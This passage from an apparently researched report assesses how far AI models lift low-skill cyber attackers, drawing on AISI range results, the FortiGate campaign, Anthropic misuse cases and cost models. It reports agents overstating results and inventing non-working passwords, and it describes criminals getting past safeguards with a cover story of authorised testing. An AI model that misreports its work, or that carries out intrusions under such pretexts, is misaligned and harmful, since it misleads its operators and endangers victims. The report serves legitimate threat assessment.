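- Hack The Box sells training for security staff, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI still needs skilled people.

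A little arithmetic makes the results easier to reconcile. Suppose a person solves a challenge alone with probability s, and the agent solves it under that person's direction with probability a. If the two outcomes are independent and either success is enough, AI adds a(1 − s) to the person's success rate. The numbers in the table are invented.

| How much direction the agent needs | Person | s | a | Added by AI |
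|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Novice | 0.05 | 0.9 | 86 points |
| Almost none | Expert | 0.6 | 0.9 | 36 points |
| A lot | Novice | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 points |
| A lot | Expert | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 points |

Experts gain more than novices from an agent that needs a lot of direction, because novices can't get much out of it. Hack The Box's slower teams fit this pattern. If the agent needs almost no direction, novices gain more because they had more room to improve, which fits RAND's retest. Who gains more therefore depends on how often an agent can finish an attack by itself, which AISI's simulations measure.

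### Attacks that a model carries out alone

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model begins with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest alone. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from Anthropic, became the first model to complete the attack.

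A harder range, "Zero Energy", followed later in the year. AISI had planted a route for the attacker in the earlier range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has no planted route and has stronger security controls. The table combines AISI's results with Zero Energy run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

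| Range | Simulated target | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
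| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The models had no login credentials and were told only to take administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing and building the range, and a model solved it the first time the range was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

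Nobody contributed any skill to these runs after they started, so a novice who could set up the same system and state the same objective would, in principle, get the same attack. The ranges are therefore strong evidence that an operation can now involve skill its operator lacks. They are weaker evidence about what novices can do today, because specialists prepared the tests and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes.

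A setup error also gave the models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than AISI had intended. In effect, they started with part of the break-in done, so the result does not show that they could have entered the network from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and from inside the network separately.

Other choices probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI regards the Zero Energy results as a conservative estimate, since larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. AISI's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the first two ranges. Performance rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the computing power used during the attack, and showed no sign of levelling off.

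### Defenders, real targets and consequences

RAND bases its feasibility scores on the attacker's ability, the attacker's willingness to attack, and a weakness in the target. The experiments concentrate on ability and mostly assume the other two.

Capture-the-flag challenges are built to have a solution, whereas a real target may have no weakness that the attacker can find. Zero Energy is a partial exception, since AISI planted no route and the models still found one. It is hard to say whether real networks are easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But it was small, had no real users or cloud services, and lacked at least one standard Windows protection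 that did not work well in the simulation.

The biggest gap in these experiments is probably the absence of defenders. AISI's earlier ranges had no defensive tools, no security staff and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching or responding. Haigh warned that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

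Leaving defenders out of a test inflates the results most for long attacks. If defenders have an independent 2 percent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of 32 steps, an otherwise perfect attacker succeeds about 52 percent of the time. At 5 percent per step, that falls to about 19 percent. These rates are invented, and a good attacker would try to avoid notice, but an agent has no reason to do so in a test without defenders. Tests also let an agent retry without consequences. Six successes in ten runs is impressive when every run starts on a fresh copy of the network, but on a real network the first failure may alert the target and spoil the next attempt.

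Defenders can also use AI, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of offence alone don't measure this offsetting gain. They call for evaluations that include people or systems able to detect an attack and respond. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, so a single success rate would be less informative than one from a fixed challenge.

Finally, participants in these experiments had permission to attack the systems, so they weren't committing a crime and lost only time if they failed. They didn't have to choose a victim, hide their identity or decide whether to risk prison. Some people who would attempt a practice challenge would never attack a company, and others would persist far longer than a volunteer if they could make money from it. The experiments also ended once participants found the hidden text or gained control of the system. Someone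 stealing model weights would still have to copy terabytes of data out of the network without anyone cutting the connection.

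## Attacks by low-skill operators who used AI

Unlike the experiments, recorded attacks had real victims, some with good defences. But they have no control group, so in every case, judging how much AI helped depends on an investigator's estimate of the attacker's original skill.

### The FortiGate campaign

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) documents one of the clearest cases. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. (A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.) The attacker searched in bulk for management pages that owners had left open to the internet, then tried commonly reused passwords. This worked without exploiting a flaw in the firewalls because the pages had weak passwords and no second login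 check.

AWS concluded that the attacker was probably one person or a small group looking for money, with no known state backing. It rated their skill before AI as low to medium. They could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but they couldn't compile a custom exploit or work out why an attempt had failed.

The attacker made up for part of this with AI-generated plans and code. They used at least two commercial AI services, one mainly to write tools and plan attacks, and another to help them move around inside particular networks. Once, they submitted the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more systems. AWS thought that the number and variety of custom tools would normally indicate a well-resourced development team. But the code, while it met the attacker's immediate needs, broke on unusual cases.

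The attacker used these tools to get well beyond the firewalls. In several organisations they took over the central directory of user accounts and copied its credentials. They also targeted backup servers, a common step before deploying ransomware, although AWS did not report that any ransomware followed.

Better-defended targets mostly stopped the attacker. The attacker's own notes record repeated failures because victims had patched the service, had closed the port, or were running a system that the exploit didn't work on. In the final assessment of one victim, the attacker conceded that the important systems were "well-protected". When the automated approach failed, the attacker usually moved on to easier targets.

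The figure of 600 counts firewalls, and some organisations owned several. We also don't know how many firewalls the attacker tried. If it was, hypothetically, 100,000, the success rate would be 0.6 percent, which is excellent for an attacker who will take any victim but nearly useless for one who wants a particular company's model weights.

Moving on from a hard target is weak evidence of impatience. Even a patient attacker has no reason to spend a month on a hard target when there are hundreds of easy ones.

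How much AI contributed to the campaign is also uncertain. AWS believes a campaign of this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. But criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before AI models could write code, so AI may have contributed little to the 600 break-ins. It probably helped more afterwards, when a very small group had to sort through hundreds of stolen configuration files and navigate unfamiliar networks.

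### Anthropic's extortion and ransomware cases

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its agent Claude Code in an extortion campaign that, in about a month, hit at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole data, threatened to publish it, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for a way in, collected passwords, disguised malicious programs and sorted the stolen data. It also worked out how much to demand from each victim and wrote ransom notes that mentioned the regulations in the victim's industry. The criminal supplied a file of standing instructions with their preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not report how many victims had paid.

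It is safer to treat this case as one fairly capable criminal doing the work of a team, because the evidence does not justify classing it as low-skill. People often cite it as an example of a novice becoming dangerous. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, write that the criminal had "limited technical skills" and cite Anthropic's report. But in its own summary of that report, Anthropic (2025) called the same person a "sophisticated cybercriminal". The standing instructions also suggest some experience, since a beginner is unlikely to have preferred methods (unless AI suggested those too).

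The second case is better evidence about low-skill operators. A seller based in the UK had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not write the encryption, or fix the program when it broke, without Claude's help. The ransomware worked, and it included ways to evade security software. The seller mostly handled the commercial side, with a price list of three packages, an anonymous website and video demonstrations. Anthropic banned the account and named no victims.

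Ransomware on its own doesn't get anyone into a network, so the buyers still had to find a way in. They could also have bought ransomware elsewhere, since criminals had long been selling and renting it. AI turned one potential customer into a supplier, which is a real gain in skill for the seller but a much smaller change for the buyers.

Another difficulty with judging skill from what people ask a model to do is that someone who asks for help with everything may be incapable or may just be saving time. In the same report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code.

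### A state-backed group using the same agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more capable attacker than the low-skill operators in this section. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, labelled it GTG-1002, and attributed it to a well-resourced group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

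Claude Code carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and tested weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

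The group already had most of what the FortiGate attacker lacked. It had built its own software to divide an operation into small tasks and track progress, and Anthropic found signs that it handed its access to other teams after the first intrusion succeeded. Its hacking tools were mostly ordinary open-source software.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is the share of the work done by AI, not a measure of uplift. A novice who leaves 85 percent of an attack to an agent may get an attack they couldn't have carried out themselves, while a state team that does the same mainly saves labour. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, and their time is the only constraint, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations (1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.1 = 10), which Rodriguez and colleagues would call throughput uplift.

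The agent's mistakes also limited the campaign. The agent often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. A professional team can do this checking, but the FortiGate attacker, who struggled to understand why attempts failed, would have found it much harder.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic warned in 2025 that less experienced groups might soon be able to carry out attacks similar to GTG-1002's. By September 2026, it was reporting that anyone could download frameworks that reproduced much of what GTG-1002 had built for itself.

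The first four cases in the table come from that September report. The Mexican case comes from *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The last comes from Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*.

| Attacker | What AI added | What the attacker already had | How far the attack got |
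|---|---|---|---|
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Help with exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and with searching victims' systems | A political motive, stolen keys to AI services, and data from older leaks | Inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work in a theft of login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours | Criminal contacts, sales channels and a supply of stolen credentials | Several large data thefts before Anthropic banned the accounts |
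| Chinese-speaking group that included two computing undergraduates | Continuous research into flaws in security products | Technical training, and one member's internship at a security company | Access or data from at least three of about 50 targets |
| Russian-speaking criminal interested in AI companies | Parallel attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days | Experience of attacking hotel-booking and financial platforms | Stole an AI vendor's keys but never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
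| One operator who attacked Mexican government agencies | Faster work on exploits, and scouting across hundreds of servers | Enough ability to direct every stage | Inside nine agencies |
| Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked company websites | Almost the entire break-in | Preferred tactics, written in under 100 characters | Into more than 100 of over 1,200 sites |

Most of these attackers were not obviously novices. Anthropic presents the hacktivist as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into serious threats, but this person built a tool for finding exposed keys and a search engine for tens of millions of stolen personal records. AI helped with the software, but a competent programmer could direct such a project more easily than a beginner.

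The attacker described by Fadilpašić (2026) in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* is a better candidate for a true novice. This person breached 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, and left some large gaps in their own work.

The attacker in the FortiGate campaign could not adapt when a network differed from the plan, but eight months later the website hacker's agents were adapting without any help. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched the agents work and described one case to Reuters. After finding no weakness in a large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel, discovered a subtle flaw in it, and got in after hours of trial and error. Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. Some of the limits that AWS observed were probably limits of the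 tools at the time, and therefore poor guides to what a low-skill attacker can do with newer ones.

This case also calls for caution, because the success rate was about 8 percent and breaching a website may not give access to anything valuable. SharkNinja, one of the victims, told Reuters that the attacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere, another victim, had found no sign of access to sensitive data. The hacker's own skill is also unknown. The short instructions show that the person used little skill in the operation, but an expert could have written them too.

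Tools of this kind have since become a product category. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* describes the best-known one, which needs little more from its user than the name of a target. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News that would-be attackers now need only the intent. Results so far have been mixed. According to the FBI, attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and stole the personal information of 67,000 people. Microsoft watched the tool make more than 111,000 login attempts in a day during an attack on 327 accounts, and saw no successful logins.

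Of these cases, the attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model is the closest to theft of model weights. The attacker wanted to use the model, which is easier than copying it, and tried more than a dozen routes. All failed, although the same person had already broken into a supplier. As in the FortiGate campaign, the attacker did well against softer targets but not against a harder one. This is a single case, reported by the company whose defences held.

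### Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts

A larger sample avoids some of the problems with individual cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

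The share of accounts with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of this rise. They also found a change in what users asked for, with finding accounts on a victim's network becoming 8.9 percent more common and developing tools 12 percent less common. These changes are modest compared with the rise in risk ratings. Many accounts may have been just below the medium-risk threshold, so a small rise in scores would have moved many of them over it.

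Technical skill, as Anthropic assessed it, was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of its variation. With 832 independent accounts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.22 to 0.34, so its weakness is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. That may be right, but the correlation alone can't establish it, because there is no equivalent figure from before AI to show whether the relationship has weakened. The way accounts entered the sample could also have reduced the correlation. If Anthropic tends to notice unskilled users only when they do something alarming, but notices skilled users more readily, the sample would miss harmless unskilled users and make unskilled users look more dangerous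 than they are.

About two-thirds of the accounts used AI to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between machines in a victim's network. This fits the FortiGate attacker, who had plenty of tools but ran into trouble once inside. The difference doesn't prove that AI is bad at the later stages of an attack, because some users may never have got into a network, and others may have done that part by hand or with another company's model. The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

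Guru and colleagues deliberately add the components of their score, so working malware gets a substantial score even when nobody has identified a victim. Models of attack success usually multiply the chances of each step instead, and this score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Adding the components is sensible for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but a rise in the score may reflect more worrying requests without any rise in successful attacks.

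The score depends partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are automated systems for spotting misuse. The company's software therefore affects both which accounts Anthropic notices and how dangerous they appear. Anthropic also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and it cannot see attackers who use other companies' models or run open-weight models themselves.

### Evidence that most criminals have gained little

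*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of criminal communities, concludes that until the end of 2025, AI mainly replaced copying code from elsewhere, checking for errors and looking up commands. Those who benefited were mostly already skilled. Low-skill criminals found little use for AI coding tools because they could get ready-made scripts. AI coding became widespread in these communities from the beginning of 2026, but only skilled members used it effectively.

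Novices could already use such scripts to carry out attacks beyond their own skill, so AI probably helps them most where no suitable script exists, as with the control panel in the website case.

The study appeared in March 2026, so it could cover only the first weeks or months of the agents in use this year. It also raises the possibility that AI could cause layoffs among software developers and that some of them could turn to crime. Criminal groups would then gain skill by recruiting these developers rather than by using chatbots or agents.

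CSIS argues that AI has mostly added "speed, volume, and noise" to familiar methods. It cites CrowdStrike's figure of an 89 percent increase in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries between 2024 and 2025, and points out that most of these attacks used existing techniques. The figure is also hard to interpret because, as more attackers take up AI, the number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries will rise even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

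In CSIS's view, mid-tier attackers gain the most because they know enough to check a model's output but previously lacked the resources to work quickly at scale. Less skilled criminals often miss the model's mistakes. For instance, two ransomware families contain the same encryption flaws because their makers relied on code from the same AI tool. Similarly, weaker teams in Hack The Box's competition often let agents run in unproductive loops.

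The claim that AI has produced few new kinds of attack has held up well. Anthropic said the same of its cases in September 2026, and Meyers said it of ARTEX. But this is weak evidence against the idea that AI raises skill, because a beginner's operation becomes more skilled when it includes an attack that used to take a professional, even if the attack is old. CSIS's description of autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" has held up less well, since Fagerland saw agents attack more than 100 websites.

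Studies of criminal communities and Anthropic's case studies conflict less than they seem to, because the former describe typical members, while Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable ones. Most low-skill criminals may have gained little from AI while a few gained a great deal. Those few may matter more to a developer guarding a valuable model, but only if AI also helps them against well-defended targets, and the recorded cases show little sign of that so far.

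### Why careless attackers are easier to find

AWS learned so much about the FortiGate campaign because the attacker had left plans, credentials and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. Fagerland found the website hacker by scanning for copies of an AI attack platform that users had accidentally exposed. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had exposed the address of their own server.

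Investigators find careless attackers more often than careful ones, so known cases overstate how common carelessness is. Suppose that 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use AI, and that investigators find half of the careless ones and 5 percent of the careful ones. Of the 55 known attackers, 50 (91 percent) would be careless, even though only half of all the attackers were. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in detection rates has a similar effect.

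If an attacker conceals their activity, a successful intrusion may never be recorded, or investigators may find the break-in without learning that AI was involved. If careless attackers tend to be less skilled, known cases will therefore exaggerate the share of AI-assisted attacks that come from low-skill operators and make AI-assisted attackers as a whole look less capable than they are.

The same selection effect weakens a popular lesson from these cases. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, warns that AI won't cover up all of a hacker's mistakes. That was true of the hackers investigators found, but they were found because of their mistakes. A novice who asked an agent how to stay hidden, and followed the advice, would be much less likely to appear in a case study.

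Failed attempts are also missing from these cases. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime, gets a refusal and gives up leaves almost no trace outside the AI company's logs. The cases show that some low-skill operators have succeeded with AI, but no one can calculate a success rate from them without a count of the people who gave up.

AI companies can see an attacker's requests even when the attacker's servers are well hidden from outside investigators. Attackers can hide their identity by using stolen keys, because the activity then appears under the name of the key's legitimate owner. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign this way for a month before Anthropic disrupted it.

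## What AI does to an attacker's budget

AI lets an attacker with a $1,000 budget pay for more of an attack, but it doesn't increase the budget.

RAND's budget ceilings have always limited skill as well as spending, because attackers had to pay people for their skill. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) cites an average American salary for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, that works out at about $60 an hour. At that rate, OC1's $1,000 buys about 17 hours of professional work, and OC2's $10,000 buys about four weeks. If software does the same work for less money, attackers can get more skill within the same ceilings.

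### Measuring a fall in the price of attacks

In 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this change roughly the way statisticians measure inflation. Just as a consumer price index follows the cost of a basket of household goods, their index would follow a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks. They chose seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks that use zero-days, after analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

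The researchers then identified the bottleneck stages from records of past break-ins and experts' estimates of relative cost. A model's effect on each stage depends on how fast it works compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much its user needs to know, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. They aim to combine the results into a "cost differential score".

AI reduces the cost of an attack most when it makes the expensive stages cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, with $8,000 spent on finding a flaw and $2,000 on everything else. If AI makes finding the flaw 90 percent cheaper, the total falls to $2,800. If it makes everything else 90 percent cheaper, the total falls to $8,200. But after the first change, everything else accounts for 71 percent of the total, so further progress in finding flaws saves much less.

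The proposal is more useful as a way of thinking than as a source of prices. Rodriguez and colleagues reported their results mainly as success rates, and the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of 50 challenges. The basket also must keep changing, because attackers will switch to whichever attacks become cheap.

### What a $20 attack leaves out

In Sperisen and colleagues' retest of RAND's challenges, AI usage fees for the whole set came to less than $20. That is less than 2 percent of OC1's budget ceiling and less than 0.2 percent of OC2's, so an amateur could apparently afford to repeat the exercise 50 times.

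A real operation also takes money and time that researchers don't spend when they attack their own practice machines. The attacker needs servers and accounts that don't lead back to them, and has to replace these when defenders block them. Avoiding detection usually means working more slowly and testing tools against security products first. An attacker who makes money also has to launder it, and may have to give a share to whoever helps.

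Failed attempts also cost money, and this is the easiest cost to include in an estimate. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* uses cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The two security companies built ten websites with flaws based on real cases, and AI models from 2025 solved nine of them. Six cost less than $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10. When the researchers gave the agents a whole domain to search instead of a single site, the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and the agents missed some of the flaws.

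Wiz Research and Irregular note that even this measure omits the cost of developing an agent, adapting it to a target and paying the person who works with it. Their one real investigation shows why that person can matter. An agent spent about an hour and 500 actions looking for the cause of a break-in and did not find it. A human investigator who had watched the agent fail then searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes.

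Let F be the fixed cost of an operation, c the cost of each attempt, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. The average cost per success is F/(np) + c/p. The table uses invented values of $2,000 for F, 5 percent for p and 100 for n, so each attacker can expect five successes.

| Cost of each attempt | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (ten hours of a professional's time) | $62,000 | $12,400 |
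| $20 | $4,000 | $800 |
| $1 | $2,100 | $420 |

Cutting the cost of an attempt from $600 to $20 makes each success about 15 times cheaper. Cutting it again to $1 only roughly halves the cost per success, because fixed costs now make up most of the total. An attacker with $1,000 still can't start this operation, however cheap the AI becomes. An attacker who wants one particular company's model weights also can't spread the fixed costs over a hundred victims.

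AI may also reduce some fixed costs, for example by setting up servers. Attackers who use stolen keys, like the French-speaking hacktivist, don't pay for the AI.

### Agents and professionals by the hour

The study by Lin and colleagues allows a more realistic comparison than most practice challenges because it used a working university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses, and the researchers scored both on the difficulty and severity of what they found. The researchers also ran two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, which directs a team of agents. Each version ran for 16 hours, but they counted only what it found in the first ten, to match the time the professionals had.

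One version used GPT-5 throughout and cost $291.47, or $18.21 an hour. The other used a mixture of models and cost $944.07, or $59 an hour. The table applies these rates, and the $60 wage, to ten hours of work.

| Tester | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 | 53.2 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $590 | 9 | $66 | 95.2 |
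| Average of the ten professionals | $600 | 6.9 | $87 | 61.2 |

The second-place finish and the $18-an-hour cost in the paper's abstract belong to different versions of the AI system. The version that finished second cost about as much as a professional. The $18-an-hour version did better than five of the ten professionals, and 45 percent of the findings it submitted were invalid.

The agents' costs cover only AI usage. A member of the research team watched them throughout for safety, and paying that person $60 an hour would raise the cheap version's cost to about $78 an hour. A criminal wouldn't need a safety observer, but someone would still have to weed out false findings. On the other hand, an average salary understates the price of hiring a professional for a short job. Lin and colleagues paid each participant a flat $2,000, or about $200 an hour for ten hours' work.

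Neither side had to spend anything to gain access or hide its activity. Everyone received a student-level account, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have stopped.

Other comparisons give very different ratios. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), an agent that attacked a practice company network cost $11.58 an hour. *AutoPT* (2024) puts the cost per website at about two cents for an agent and $310 for a human tester paid $62 an hour, a ratio of nearly 13,000 to 1. But that agent succeeded only 41 percent of the time, and the paper warns that its figures are not the exact cost of a real attack. Ratios will tend to be much larger when they are based on short, simple tasks rather than hourly rates, because an agent may finish such a task in minutes.

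For the lowest tiers, being able to buy help in small amounts may matter more than saving on wages. An amateur was unlikely to hire a professional, especially for just ten minutes, but can easily spend $2 on one agent run.

### How much skill more money buys

For easy tasks, a few dollars buys almost all the skill that AI can offer, so an attacker's budget hardly affects their skill. For hard tasks, budget still matters because agents do better when they can work for longer, and the extra work costs money.

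AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular in early 2026. Performance rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt, the same logarithmic pattern as on AISI's simulated networks. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even with the higher limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

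In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, that is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time spending doubles, or 18 points each time it grows tenfold. Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85 per 100 million tokens, so 50 million would cost about $42. The table extends the curve to RAND's two lowest budget ceilings, assuming the attacker spends the whole budget on one attempt.

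| Spending on AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| $42 | 30% |
| $1,000 (OC1's ceiling) | 55% |
| $10,000 (OC2's ceiling) | 72% |

This goes far beyond the range AISI tested, and a real curve would have to flatten before it reached 100 percent. Still, it illustrates that with logarithmic returns, an attacker with ten times as much money gains only 18 percentage points. Such returns are fairly favorable to poor attackers, because the first few dollars raise the success rate the most.

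AI helps an attacker with a small budget less when a task requires a minimum number of tokens, because an attacker who runs out of money before reaching that minimum may get nothing useful. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the fewest tokens with which any agent solved a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks needed millions, while week-long work runs into billions. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

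OC1's $1,000 budget buys about 1.2 billion tokens at Opus 4.6's price. That should cover many tasks that take an expert a day or two, but a task that needs 5 billion tokens would cost about $4,250, which only OC2 and above could afford. This boundary between OC1 and OC2 is rough, since tasks of the same length vary a lot in the tokens they need, and it will move as prices fall.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that all ten models they compared on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. They suggest that results at high token budgets help assess the threat from well-resourced attackers, while results at low budgets help assess misuse by everyone else. Newer models also solved these challenges with fewer tokens, which helps attackers with small budgets.

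Spending more on a weak model doesn't always improve its results. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before it reached the 100-million-token limit, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond its ability. To get further, its user would have needed a better model, which a bigger budget doesn't always buy.

### Permission to use the strongest models

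Developers now keep some of their most capable hacking models from the general public. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber as a preview for security professionals only, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, which an OC1 attacker could afford, but an ordinary customer can't switch off the model's cyber safeguards as AISI did. For an attack this difficult, an amateur may run into these restrictions well before running out of money.

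A bigger budget doesn't help an attacker much in getting permission to use a restricted AI model. A crime syndicate with $1 million shouldn't pass a developer's vetting any more easily than an amateur with $1,000. If vetting works, criminals in OC1 to OC3 all have to choose from the same public and open-weight models, which reduces the advantage of having more money. The syndicate can still try to bribe a vetted user or buy a stolen account, and the most capable states may build their own models.

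Open-weight models limit how long such restrictions can stay effective. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading ones trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, and AISI considers that evidence weaker.

Attackers who wait for an open-weight model also pay less. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

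Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from this progress that arguing about access to the strongest models has become pointless. That seems too strong, because in a few months defenders can fix many of the flaws that a restricted model finds, and an attacker who gets a similar model later can't use a flaw that every target has patched.

The lag may also change. If it stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, between August and November of that year. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

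AI has therefore made an attacker's budget a worse guide to skill, especially at the low end, even though the budget itself hasn't changed. A defender can no longer assume that an attacker with only $1,000 will be amateurish. Knowing that an attacker has $1 million is still informative, because that money pays for longer runs on hard targets, infrastructure, and people who can tell when the agent is wrong.

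## Whether AI also brings access, patience or legal reach

AI lets attackers do more with a small budget but doesn't increase it. It can't directly give them prior access, such as a place on a company's payroll or inside its data centre, but it can help them get hired by assisting with written applications, interviews and coding tests.

### North Korean workers who depend on AI

The main counterexample comes from North Korea. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea’s IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, describe a scheme that has run for at least five years. The regime sends people by the thousand to neighbouring countries, where they use false identities to get remote jobs with companies in richer ones. Their wages bring money to a heavily sanctioned government. (Conant and Tilley work for Okta, which sells login and identity software.)

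In August 2025 Anthropic reported that workers in the scheme used Claude at every stage. It helped them invent career histories, tailor applications to job adverts and answer questions during live coding tests. About 80 percent of their use was consistent with already having a job, so Claude mostly helped them keep jobs rather than get them.

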